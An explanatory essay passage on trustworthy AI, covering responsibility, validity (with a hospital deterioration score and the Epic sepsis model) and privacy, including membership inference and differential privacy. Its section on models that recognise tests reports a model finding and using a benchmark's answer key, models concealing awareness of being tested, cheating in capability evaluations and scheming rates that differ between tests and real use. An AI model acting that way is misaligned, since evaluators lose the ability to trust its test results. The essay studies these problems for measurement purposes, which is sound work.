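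They also see little sense in labelling a complex system trustworthy before it goes on sale, because an organisation has to keep earning trust through controls, communication and accountability. The label may not produce trust either. Studies find that trust in institutions and acceptance of risk are correlated, but it isn't clear which causes which. If people accept a technology's risks because they already trust the regulator, the Act can't create trust unless the public already has some.

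Some of this criticism is too harsh. The draft Act, like the final one, required providers to keep monitoring high-risk systems after sale, so the check before sale was never meant to be the last. Officials can also inspect a risk file, which they can't do with goodwill. Ho and Caals defend the Act on similar grounds. They argue that nobody can investigate every system they depend on, so the Act sets requirements that serve as "proxies of trustworthiness", and patients can depend on checks that others have made. They concede that the standard proxies are inadequate for systems still in supervised trials. A proxy is also useful only if it tracks what it stands for, and Laux and colleagues doubt that acceptable risk tracks trustworthiness.

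A more promising defence is to accept that the judgement is about values and make it openly. In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) examined the draft's requirement that providers reduce risks "as far as possible". The wording came from EU law on medical devices, where the Commission had read it as leaving no room for considering cost. Manufacturers were never likely to ignore cost, so the strict rule encouraged them to hide the trade-off, and some consultants advised them to keep their economic analysis in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's amendments, under which a provider would weigh costs and benefits and justify the result. They also wanted regulators and affected people to have a say.

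The final Act requires providers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, and still requires someone to judge the remaining risk acceptable. For the hospital's score, someone must decide how many missed deteriorations are tolerable. The patients who would bear the risk have no guaranteed part in that decision.

### Four senses of "responsible"

"Responsible" causes a different problem, because it has several meanings even when it refers to people.

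- **Causing.** A worn cable can be responsible for a fire. This sense implies no blame and applies to objects as easily as to people.
- **Having a duty.** A ward manager is responsible for the night shift before anything has happened on it.
- **Being answerable.** Other people may fairly ask someone why they acted as they did, and blame them if the reasons are bad.
- **Being liable.** The law can make someone pay compensation or a penalty, in some cases without any fault on their part.

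Software can be responsible for an outcome only in the sense of causing it. It can't owe a duty, give reasons of its own or pay damages. This is much less controversial than the claim that software can't be trustworthy. Ryan uses it to support that claim, drawing on an account of trust in which the trusted party must be someone others can properly blame. Although "responsible" describes the machine in the phrase "responsible AI", nearly all the requirements the phrase covers apply to people.

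Someone is accountable when a particular person or body can require them to explain and justify what they did, and can impose consequences. Responsibility without accountability is common. For example, a hospital may make a nurse responsible for reviewing every alert but never check whether the reviews happened. The reverse also occurs, as when a chief executive has to answer to a regulator for a mistake made three levels below. Records help make accountability possible, but someone must also have the power to demand an explanation.

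### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Andreas Matthias gave the best-known version of the argument. He holds that it is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it. The maker of an ordinary machine has that control because they specified what it does. But the maker of a learning system specifies how it learns, and its behaviour then depends on data and on situations that the maker didn't foresee. The person using it has no more control than the maker. Matthias, as quoted by Ryan, writes that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to assume responsibility for them.

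Ryan answers that companies have a duty to make sure their products don't cause harm, and that they still have this duty when a product is more autonomous. It would be absurd for a carmaker to deny responsibility for a crash because the car had made the decision itself. Some object that holding companies responsible will slow progress, and Ryan replies that it would be good if companies became more careful as a result.

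This shows that somebody should have the duty and pay for the damage, but it doesn't fully answer Matthias, who asks when blame is fair. If no one could have foreseen an error, a vendor can owe compensation for it without deserving blame.

The better reply is that people can have some control over how often a system causes harm without controlling each output. The developers of the hospital's score couldn't have said which patients it would miss, but they measured how often it misses them. Other people chose the training records, the threshold, the wards and the instructions to staff. These choices gave them a good deal of control over the rate of harm, so it is fair to ask them about it. A narrower gap remains for kinds of harm that nobody could reasonably have anticipated. It is likely to be wider for systems that keep learning in use or act on their own than for a fixed model that produces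 a number.

In a hospital, the more common difficulty is that many people each had some control. The vendor can point to the threshold, the managers can point to the vendor's documentation, and the nurse can say that the screen showed no alert. Policymakers try to prevent this by assigning duties before anything goes wrong.

### How policy assigns duties

The AI Act divides duties mainly between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. The provider of a high-risk system must make it comply with the Act, run a quality management system, have its conformity assessed and correct faults that emerge later. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system in use and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. In December 2026 these duties did not yet apply to AI in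 medical devices.

The roles of developer and user can overlap. Laux and colleagues note that a user who supplies training data to the developer is involved in both. This may apply to hospitals, since deterioration scores are built from their records. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or sells it under its own name, takes on the provider's duties under the Act.

In Canada, the assistant deputy minister must ensure that a programme's automated system meets the government's requirements. This duty applies even if the official knows little about the model and has no influence on any single output, which avoids the problem that Matthias raised. Japan's principles, which Toney-Wails and colleagues quote, are looser and give responsibilities to "those who are able to mitigate negative impacts". That is a sensible test, but after an accident several parties could each argue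 that another was better placed to mitigate the harm.

Private organisations can follow a management-system standard, which sets requirements for how an organisation runs its work rather than for how a product performs. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It requires top management to assign responsibilities and authorities and make them known. Its controls include defining AI roles, giving staff a way to report concerns, and dividing responsibilities among the organisation, its suppliers and its customers. Auditors can certify that an organisation meets the standard. If the hospital's vendor held a certificate, the hospital would have evidence that someone at the vendor is in charge of tasks such as investigating errors, but not of how often the score is wrong.

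The most detailed allocation is for companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. They can sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets the part of the code on who inside a company manages systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from such models. A signatory must allocate four responsibilities:

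| Responsibility | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Risk oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk |
| Risk ownership | Managing the risks from the models directly |
| Risk support and monitoring | Helping the owners of the risk and checking on their work |
| Risk assurance | Telling the company's supervisory body whether all this is adequate |

The separation means that the people who manage a risk aren't the only ones who judge how well they manage it. The code also requires companies to give everyone with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code doesn't apply to the hospital's score, but the hospital could use the same principle, because a nurse who has to answer alerts from three wards at once doesn't have the means to do so.

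### Why fairness and human oversight end up under "responsible"

Frameworks for responsible AI usually include fairness and human oversight, though neither is obviously a kind of responsibility. For oversight, the connection is fairly direct. Toney-Wails and colleagues found that Australia, Canada and Japan all discuss human intervention as part of accountability. They infer from the Australian and Canadian texts that an operator who can stop a harmful system is accountable for stopping it. The documents leave open whether the operator should approve every action or only monitor the system and intervene when necessary.

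Fairness involves human responsibility partly because people who think a system has treated them unfairly need someone to complain to. Australia and the UK both emphasise that affected people should be able to challenge a decision, and Australia also raises the possibility of compensation. Someone must also choose between competing measures of fairness and defend that choice, because no calculation can make it.

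Treating fairness and oversight as responsibilities of people has drawbacks. Fairness also depends on a system's outputs, so a hospital that appoints a director of fairness still has to count how many deteriorations the score misses in each group of patients. Oversight can shift blame to staff lower in the hierarchy, because once a document describes the nurse as the human overseer, every software error can look like the nurse's failure to catch it.

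### One missed alert

Suppose the hospital has set its threshold at 94. At three in the morning a nurse notices that a patient is short of breath, sees no alert and moves on to someone else. The patient's score is 90. Two hours later the patient collapses.

The software need not have malfunctioned. At that threshold, the score gave no warning in about one in six of the Yale New Haven stays in which the patient deteriorated, so everyone involved could have known there would be patients like this one.

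| Sense of "responsible" | Vendor | Hospital | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing | Built a model that gave this patient 90 | Set the threshold at 94 | Moved on without calling a doctor |
| Having a duty | To tell buyers how often the score misses a deterioration | To plan for misses and train staff not to take silence as reassurance | To assess a breathless patient, with or without an alert |
| Being answerable | To the hospital and regulators, for the model and its documentation | To the family, for the threshold, training and staffing | To the hospital and the professional regulator, for the decision at three o'clock |
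| Being liable | Perhaps, if a court finds the software defective | Perhaps, for its own negligence or the nurse's | Perhaps, for negligence |

The vendor, the hospital and the nurse all helped to cause the outcome, so causal responsibility doesn't do much to settle who is to blame. Their duties matter more, and those duties depend on one another. If the vendor advertised the score's success rate without explaining the misses, the hospital couldn't plan for them. If the hospital knew about the misses and didn't tell its staff, it is harder to blame the nurse for being reassured when the screen showed no alert, though a nurse trained for exactly this situation has a weaker excuse.

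The people who are legally liable for a harm may not be the people to blame for it, and it may be that nobody is liable. An EU directive of 2024 treats software as a product and lets injured people claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must still show that the product was defective, and a miss within the miss rate the vendor disclosed may not count as a defect. The family could then have a claim against the hospital or no claim at all, even though the software contributed to the harm.

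The family may first want an explanation. If the hospital had put one person in charge of the threshold, as Canada does for its government programmes, they would know whom to ask why it was 94 and not lower. They may also feel betrayed. On Ryan's account, the score can't have betrayed them, but the vendor could have, by hiding how often the score misses patients, and so could the hospital, by letting staff take the lack of an alert to mean that a patient was well.

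## Validity: evidence that a system does its job

Blame for the missed alert depended partly on how often the score misses a deterioration. The published rate, about one in six, is useful only if it holds on this hospital's wards and if the researchers who calculated it were really counting deteriorations.

NIST uses the ISO 9000 definition of validation, which requires objective evidence about a specific intended use, so a system is valid only for a particular use. There may be good evidence for using a score to decide which patients a nurse sees first, but none for using the same score to decide who can go home.

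Accuracy, reliability and robustness are easy to confuse with validity. NIST takes its definitions of them from the ISO/IEC vocabulary.

| Property | Meaning | A case where it holds and another fails |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Evidence shows that the system meets the requirements of its intended use | A score works well on adult wards, its intended use, but fails on children: valid, not robust |
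| Accuracy | Results are close to the true values, or to values accepted as true | Software that never raises an alert is right about most patients, because most don't deteriorate: accurate, not valid |
| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, for a stated time under stated conditions | A score arrives every 15 minutes all year, as the contract requires, but is often wrong: reliable, not accurate |
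| Robustness | The system keeps its level of performance in varied circumstances | A score is equally poor in every hospital: robust, not valid |

If 3 per cent of patients deteriorate, software that never raises an alert is correct for 97 per cent of them. For this reason NIST wants developers to measure false alarms and misses separately. It also wants them to use test data that represent the expected conditions of use, and warns that accuracy and robustness can conflict. For instance, developers who fit a score closely to one hospital's records may make it less accurate at other hospitals.

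### Fitness for use and construct validity

Policy texts tend to conflate two questions about validity: whether a system is fit for its intended use, and whether a test measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Psychologists call the second construct validity. A construct is a quality, such as intelligence, that people can't measure directly the way they measure height. NIST's chapter on trustworthiness covers fitness for use and calls for accuracy figures that hold beyond the training conditions, but it doesn't mention construct validity.

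The hospital's score shows why both questions matter. Test results are evidence that a score is fit for its purpose only if the test measures the right thing. The score's developers counted a deterioration when a patient died or needed intensive care. Deaths are easy to count, but a move to intensive care also depends on whether a bed is free and how cautious the doctors are. A score could predict such moves well because it reflected the habits of cautious doctors. It would then do very well in tests but still be unfit for finding the patients whom doctors overlook.

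*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) sets out several parts of construct validity for tests of AI. A test has content validity if it covers every important aspect of the quality it is meant to measure. A test that counts only deaths and intensive care leaves out patients who had a crisis and recovered on the ward. A test has predictive validity if its results predict later performance. The developers' results on stored records had a good deal of predictive validity, because the system's scores distinguished between patients only slightly less well in live use.

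A finding has external validity if it holds in other settings, as *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines the term. The hospital's score performed somewhat worse in some health systems than in others but remained useful in all of them. Another widely used hospital model did much worse.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and patients are more likely to survive with early treatment. Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals, built a model to predict it. The data came from over 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported that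 the model scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.76 means that, given a random patient who develops sepsis and a random patient who doesn't, the model gives the first a higher risk 76 per cent of the time.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on their own hospital's records, covering 38,455 stays in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of them. The researchers defined sepsis in a way close to the official US definitions, and ignored any score the model produced after a clinician had acted. The model scored 0.63. It raised an alert in 18 per cent of stays but missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis. Only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case.

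Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported Epic's reply that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would then miss more than the 67 per cent of cases it already missed. The figure of 0.63 wouldn't change, because it summarises performance across all thresholds.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave a better explanation for the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict the cases clinicians noticed, at the time they noticed them, but clinicians miss some cases. Singh criticized Epic for using a definition that meant little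 to hospitals or patients, but didn't accuse it of miscalculating. The model's failure in a new hospital was therefore partly due to poor construct validity, which had been a problem from the start.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) supports the Michigan result. It combined three studies with 922,754 patients or stays and found an average of 0.65. Chance explained almost none of the variation between sites, so the average is a poor guide to any one hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with results from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

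Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), including two of the 2021 researchers, tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems. The second version did much better, scoring between 0.82 and 0.92, while the first scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. However, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

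The new version still needs checking in each hospital. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. At those settings, 13 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis in Michigan and 25 per cent at Emory. The test also left out 30 per cent of Michigan's sepsis cases. These patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available, and the model can't make reliable predictions that early.

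Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, show how much such results depend on the definition of sepsis. They ran the second version during 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals, without showing staff the scores, and compared its predictions with three established definitions.

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | Model's score |
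|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health monitoring | 3,881 | 0.85 |

Every row used the same model and the same patients. Changing the patients affected the results even more than changing the definition. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, most of whom were probably easy to recognise as low-risk. For patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the Sepsis-3 figure fell from 0.89 to 0.75, and this lower figure should matter more to a ward manager.

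Wong and colleagues didn't study whether the model saves lives. Answering that question requires evidence that access to the AI caused the difference in results, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls internal validity. If a hospital's purpose is to reduce deaths, good predictions are only part of the evidence that the model is fit for that purpose.

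### What language-model benchmarks measure

Suppose the hospital also wants a language model to draft discharge letters, and the vendor quotes the model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Construct validity is harder to establish for this score than for a sepsis prediction, because researchers can check the prediction against what later happened to the patient but have no comparable outcome for checking whether a model can "reason".

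Bean and colleagues reviewed how benchmark designers deal with this. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and reduced them to 2,189 by keyword and then to 522 with the help of a language model. A team of 29 experts read those and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each one, a reviewer answered questions about the quality the benchmark was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims its authors made.

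About 78 per cent of the papers defined the quality they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", were contested. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12 per cent, the designers took all their material from whatever was readily available, and in another 27 per cent, some of it. Only 16 per cent of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and only 53 per cent gave any evidence of construct validity.

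Reusing convenient test material can distort a result without anyone noticing. Some benchmarks take questions from a mathematics exam that keeps the arithmetic easy because calculators are banned. Bean and colleagues point out that doing well on those questions doesn't predict how a model will handle larger numbers. They also examined GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics problems, and judged it generally valid for school mathematics but less clearly so for "logical reasoning". Models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions were in their training data.

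The percentages are less exact than they look. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Answers that required judgement, such as whether a definition is contested, are less certain than simpler ones, such as whether a paper contains a statistical test. The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, which vendors may well quote.

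One way to check a construct is to see whether different tests of it agree. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the simplest mathematical model for this, which treats a benchmark result x as x = λθ + ε, where θ is an ability shared across benchmarks, λ is how strongly the benchmark reflects that ability, and ε is an error peculiar to the benchmark. If several mathematics benchmarks measure the same ability, their results should correlate with each other more strongly than with results on unrelated benchmarks. Agreement isn't proof, though, since multiple-choice benchmarks might agree because they all reward skill at multiple-choice questions.

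### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. The hospital's score does, because the same 97 facts always produce the same number. Language models can detect signs that they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result.

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had identified the test it was taking as BrowseComp, a test of web research, and then found and used the answer key. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, treat this as a failure of construct validity, because the result reflected both research skill and the ability to exploit a benchmark. They also cite Anthropic's work on reading models' internal states, which found signs that a model recognised a test in about 26 per cent of problems in one coding benchmark, but in under 1 per cent of real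 conversations.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring how much a model's behaviour differs between tests and ordinary use. Their evaluation differential is P<sub>T</sub> − P<sub>D</sub>, where P<sub>T</sub> is how often the model does something in test-like conditions and P<sub>D</sub> is how often it does so in ordinary use. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5 per cent of tests, and its developer claims a rate of at most 10 per cent in use. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25 per cent and the claim is false.

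An average over tests and real use can hide a difference in how a model behaves in each. One model might refuse every harmful request in tests and none in use, while another refuses half of them in both. If an evaluator samples equally from tests and use, both models have a refusal rate of 50 per cent. More runs would make that figure more precise but wouldn't reveal the difference.

It is less clear how often recognising a test changes what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Schoen and colleagues, who found that adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed the rate of covert actions. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who made similar changes to openly available models and found small effects at most. The experiments used different models and tasks, so both results may be right. *Evaluation Awareness in Language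 Models* (2026) reports that models trained on documents about how evaluations work scored as safer without mentioning that they were being tested.

The UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 could identify tests 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, according to *Evaluation Awareness* by IAPS, a US think tank. Evaluators therefore can't rely on models to disclose that they recognise a test. The institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also reports that models cheated in all its capability evaluations. A model that exploits a flaw in a task can appear to have an ability it lacks.

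Keeping test questions secret solves part of the problem. In July 2026 NIST announced an evaluation programme that will grade models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). A model can't have memorised questions it has never seen, but it may still detect that they are test questions. The hospital would learn more by having doctors check a sample of the discharge letters the model writes in ordinary work.

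### Is validity a precondition for the rest?

NIST treats validity as the basis for its other characteristics of trustworthy AI. Raji, Kumar and colleagues made the case for this a year earlier in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022). They argue that many AI products don't work, but that people who debate whether a product is fair or explainable often assume it does. Audits of hiring software, for example, usually check whether it selects different groups at similar rates, but seldom whether it picks good employees. A product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its harms, and it shouldn't be on the market.

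Raji and colleagues collected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which an AI system's failure caused harm. Michigan's unemployment system falsely flagged over 20,000 people for fraud. Idaho discarded two-thirds of its records because of errors, then built a formula for disability assistance from the rest. Other products attempt something impossible, such as detecting criminality from a face. Treating these as product failures is useful because consumer protection law already covers misleading claims and defective goods.

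Raji and colleagues selected the cases because the technology had failed, so the cases show how AI products fail but not how often. Their argument is strongest for products that don't work at all, but many are mediocre. The first Epic model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom staff hadn't treated in time, but it also issued alerts in nearly a fifth of all hospital stays. Judging whether it was worthwhile requires weighing that benefit against the burden of the alerts, which Raji and colleagues think is unnecessary when a product is broken.

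Validation also can't show that a purpose is legitimate, because it takes the intended use as given. Suppose a hospital bought software to predict which nurses would join a strike, so that it could dismiss them first. Objective evidence might confirm that the predictions were accurate, but greater accuracy would only increase the harm. NIST accepts that people must separately decide whether AI is an appropriate tool for a given purpose.

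A system must be valid before it is put to use, but duties to the people it affects apply whether or not it works. A vendor that builds a useless score still holds the patient records it used, and a leak would expose those patients just as badly as if the score worked. Privacy questions often come before validity is established, because researchers need patients' records to find out whether a model is valid. Studies by Wong and colleagues and by Dutta and colleagues together used data from more than 425,000 hospital visits. Review boards waived patient consent for both studies because they considered the risk minimal, and they had to decide this before anyone knew how well the model worked in those hospitals.

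## Privacy-preserving: what is protected, and from whom

The word "privacy" has at least four senses, and whether the patients in the sepsis studies kept their privacy depends on which one is meant. NIST combines several of them when it lists anonymity, confidentiality and control as values that should guide the design of AI.

In the simplest sense, privacy means secrecy, so people with no legitimate need for the data can't see them. It can also mean control, so that patients decide who may use their records and for what. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a third idea, contextual integrity, under which information may flow as long as it follows the norms of the setting it came from. A patient with HIV expects the doctor to tell the ward nurse but not the patient's employer. Data protection law also imposes duties on anyone who handles personal data, whether or not the data are secret.

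A system can respect one of these and violate another. The sepsis researchers may have kept every record secret, but the patients had no control over how their records were used. Suppose a patient signs a form letting the hospital share records with "selected partners", and one partner uses them to set the price of life insurance. The patient exercised control, at least formally, but information meant for treatment has ended up in a setting with different norms. The law differs from all three. It allows some uses without consent, and it can forbid a hospital from keeping old records that nobody needs, however securely it stores them.

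"Privacy-preserving" usually means something close to secrecy. It covers the model as well as the database, because a model can reveal some of the records it was trained on.

### What a trained model can reveal

In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's record tries to find out whether it was in a model's training data. Models tend to make more confident predictions on records they were trained on. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes the standard method, which dates from 2017. The attacker trains imitation models on other records, compares their confidence on records that were and weren't in their training data, and trains a classifier to tell the two apart. The attacker then applies the classifier to the real model's output for the person's record to infer whether the model was trained on it.

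A successful attack may do little harm. An attacker who learns that someone's record helped to train the hospital's score learns only that the person was once a patient in one of a few Illinois hospitals. Membership in a study of addiction treatment would reveal much more. Even then, according to *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership* (2026), attackers can rarely draw certain conclusions about a person's attributes. The person can plausibly deny the inference if the training data cover only a sample of the population, and their membership was already known if the data cover everyone.

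Medical models are more likely than most to leak their training data because hospitals often have few records to train on, and a model with few examples is more likely to memorise them. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026), which tests models of heart recordings, cites evidence that a model can leak data even if it does well on new patients. *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (2026) describes an attack that identifies whole groups of patients a clinical model learned from, such as participants in a small study or people with a rare type of cancer. However, *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient* (2026) reports that models which generate artificial patient records can preserve privacy without enormous training sets.

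The attack works on language models, but not very well. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to run one of the strongest known versions. Its score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, stayed below 0.7 under ordinary training conditions. When they trained one model with two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it, the score rose from 0.620 to 0.744. A hospital that adapts a language model with several passes over a small collection of its own discharge letters is probably closer to the second case.

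Language models can also reproduce text from their training data. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, found that this happens more with larger models and with text that occurs repeatedly. To check that such output isn't guesswork, *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) compares emails that a model was trained on with emails that it wasn't. The most effective method recovered 6.33 per cent of the email addresses in the training emails and 0.11 per cent of those in the others. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, obtained long, nearly verbatim passages of books from four commercial products, in two cases by simply asking. A patient's letter should be much harder to recover than a famous book, because it may occur only once in the training data while the book occurs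 many times.

Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could detect that a text was in a model's training data and how easily they could extract that text from the model. A vendor that has tested for one kind of leak therefore has little evidence about the other.

### Memorising a patient or learning medicine

A medical model is supposed to infer things about patients, which makes leaks hard to recognise. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) give an example in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*. A model should suggest tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but it shouldn't suggest it for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain merely because that patient had tuberculosis in the training data.

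They tested a model that continues a patient's history as a series of medical codes. They removed every code for a sensitive condition from a real training record, gave the model part of what remained, and checked whether it still predicted the condition. Given only basic facts such as age, its predictions were little better than chance (0.55 to 0.62, depending on the type of condition). Given the first 50 codes, they rose to between 0.72 and 0.75. Some of this was legitimate medical inference, as when the model predicted HIV in one case from a very low count of a type of immune cell. But for one 48-year-old, it predicted alcohol abuse in 31 per cent of its attempts from little more than a history of falls.

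To distinguish memorisation from generalisation, Tonekaboni and colleagues changed the patient's age and ran the model again. If a small change makes the diagnosis disappear, the model has probably memorised that patient; otherwise, it is probably applying a general pattern. In two cases they show in detail, the diagnosis remained for people of similar ages. Their membership test also found no statistically significant leak. They were more concerned about patients with rare diagnoses and those over 85, who are easier to identify if anything leaks.

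### Differential privacy

Tests like these can only show that particular attacks failed. Differential privacy, which researchers introduced in 2006, is a mathematical limit that holds against any attack on the output, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The idea is that an analysis should give nearly the same results whether or not any one person's data are in it. A procedure is differentially private if

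Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every pair of neighbouring data sets D and D′ and every set of outputs S.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D and D′ | Two data sets that differ only in one person's data; either can be the one that contains it |
| M | The procedure that turns data into an output, such as a count or a trained model, with some randomness |
| S | Any set of possible outputs, such as "a count above 400" |
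| Pr[M(D) ∈ S] | The probability that M, applied to D, gives an output in S |
| e | A mathematical constant, about 2.718 |
| ε (epsilon) | The limit on how much one person's data can change the probabilities; 0 means no change |
| δ (delta) | A small allowance for outcomes that break the limit set by ε |

M has to be random. If a hospital publishes an exact count of its patients with HIV, adding one such patient changes the count from 411 to 412 with certainty, so an exact count can't satisfy the definition with any useful ε and δ. A count with random noise added can satisfy it, but is less accurate.

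The allowance δ should be far smaller than one divided by the number of people in the data. A procedure that picks one of a million people at random and publishes that person's full record satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ of one in a million, even though it completely exposes someone every time.

A survey method called randomised response shows how ε works. Suppose managers want to know how many nurses have ever dismissed an alert without checking the patient. Each nurse tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, the nurse answers truthfully. If it lands tails, the nurse tosses again and answers "yes" for heads or "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. A nurse therefore gives the true answer with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 and the opposite with probability 1/4.

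A nurse who has dismissed an alert says "yes" with probability 3/4, and one who hasn't says "yes" with probability 1/4. For either answer, the larger probability is three times the smaller. The definition therefore holds with e<sup>ε</sup> = 3 and δ = 0, which gives ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

The managers can still estimate p, the true share of nurses who have dismissed an alert, because the expected share of "yes" answers is 3p/4 + (1 − p)/4, or 1/4 + p/2. If 40 per cent say "yes", the estimate for p is 30 per cent. The managers learn much less about any single nurse. Before the survey they might have put the chance that a particular nurse had dismissed an alert at 30 per cent, and a "yes" raises it only to about 56 per cent.

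### How large is a large epsilon?

Because ε is an exponent, the protection weakens quickly as ε grows. The table shows the effect of using other values of ε in the nurses' survey. The last column is for a manager who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a nurse has dismissed an alert, and then hears that nurse say "yes".

| ε | e<sup>ε</sup> | Chance of a true answer | Manager's suspicion after a "yes" |
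|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1.1 (ln 3) | 3 | 75% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88.1% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

At ε = 10, a nurse gives a false answer about once in 22,000 times, so the survey provides almost no privacy. These are worst cases, since randomised response leaks as much as ε permits and many other procedures leak less. Near and Darais (2023), in a draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, report a consensus that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many organisations choose values between 1 and 20. Near and Darais warn that values near the top of that range sometimes protect people in practice, but not always.

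The ε values also add up across analyses. Ten analyses of the same records, each with an ε of 0.1, have a combined limit of 1, so an organisation that keeps running new analyses on its data needs a total "privacy budget".

### Judging a vendor's claim

Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) published the final version of the guidelines, SP 800-226, in March. NIST explained that a software vendor may promise that nobody can re-identify a person in a database, and that buyers need a consistent way to assess such promises.

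Knowing ε isn't enough for that, so the draft adds the unit of privacy, meaning what counts as one person's data when D and D′ differ. The hospital's score produces dozens of results per stay, and some patients have many stays. A guarantee that covers a single set of measurements would give little protection to a patient who contributed thousands. Two products with the same ε may therefore offer very different protection, and a buyer can't compare them directly if their δ or unit differs.

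Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) shows how much the unit of protection matters. Google trained this billion-parameter language model with differential privacy from start to finish, capping the influence of each training example and adding noise. This made the model considerably weaker than ordinary models of its size. When the developers gave it the beginnings of about a million training passages, they detected no memorised continuations, whereas every ordinary model in the same family had memorised some text.

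VaultGemma's privacy guarantee limits ε to 2 for each passage of 1,024 tokens, or pieces of words. Some documents went into the training mixture up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as separate. Since the limit grows in proportion to the number of passages a person contributes, someone whose text appears in seven passages has a limit of 14, which is a very weak guarantee. Tests did not detect memorisation, which suggests that the real protection is much better, but they do not prove it.

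The Google team also warns against the common shortcut of applying differential privacy only when adapting an existing model to new data. If the hospital's vendor did this with discharge letters, the guarantee would cover the letters but not the enormous amount of text used in the original training, so calling the whole model "private" would be misleading.

Differential privacy covers only what the procedure releases. Near and Darais note that a breach of the raw data makes the guarantee worthless, so buyers also have to check security, access and how much data the vendor collected.

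### Four techniques compared
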